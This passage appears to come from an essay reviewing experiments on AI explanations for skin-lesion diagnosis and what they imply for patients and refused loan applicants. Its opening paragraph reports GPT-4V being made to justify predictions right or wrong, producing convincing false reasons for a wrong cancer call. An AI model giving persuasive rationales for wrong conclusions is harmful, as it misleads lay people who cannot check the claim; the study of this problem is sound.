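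GPT-4V was used to justify the AI's prediction, right or wrong. When the AI classified a harmless but irregular mole as cancer, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a recognised warning sign. Lay people have little means of judging such a claim. A newer language model might notice more errors if it were allowed to disagree with the prediction, but if it still had to defend the prediction, its better writing could make a wrong one more convincing.

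Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that physicians benefited most from the AI's prediction alone, but the difference between that and written explanations was not statistically significant. Physicians who got written explanations were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong, whereas lay people's confidence matched their accuracy less well when the AI was wrong.

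Wrong AI predictions barely lowered the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their expertise. Part of the reason may be that their accuracy had little room to fall, since their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise matters. The share who were right only when the AI was right was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians.

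Expertise does not fully protect people from deferring to the AI in this way. The share of physicians who did so was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's prediction and a written explanation before making their own diagnosis than when they diagnosed first. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the model's is a simple precaution, and it is consistent with the apartment experiments. But in Xu and colleagues' experiments, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy.

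Experience doesn't always affect how much people gain from explanations. The dermatologists' gains were unrelated to how experienced they were. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), who studied how sonographers respond to a model's predictions, write that it is still poorly understood how explanations help improve clinical decisions. Beginners can gain more from a good model, but they are also less able to notice a bad one. Among Xu and colleagues' lay participants, those who deferred to the AI had been right 65.8% of the time on their own, compared with 72.5% for the others.

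An explanation that is safe for doctors or loan officers may therefore not be safe for their patients or customers. The experiments with lay people also apply only partly to a refused borrower. Their participants had to accept or reject a model's advice, but an applicant receives an explanation after the bank has decided, and uses it to look for errors, contest the refusal or plan another application. None of these experiments measured whether explanations help with those tasks. Applicants know their own income and payment history, so they may be better than the bank's staff at spotting a wrong entry, even if they are worse at judging the model.
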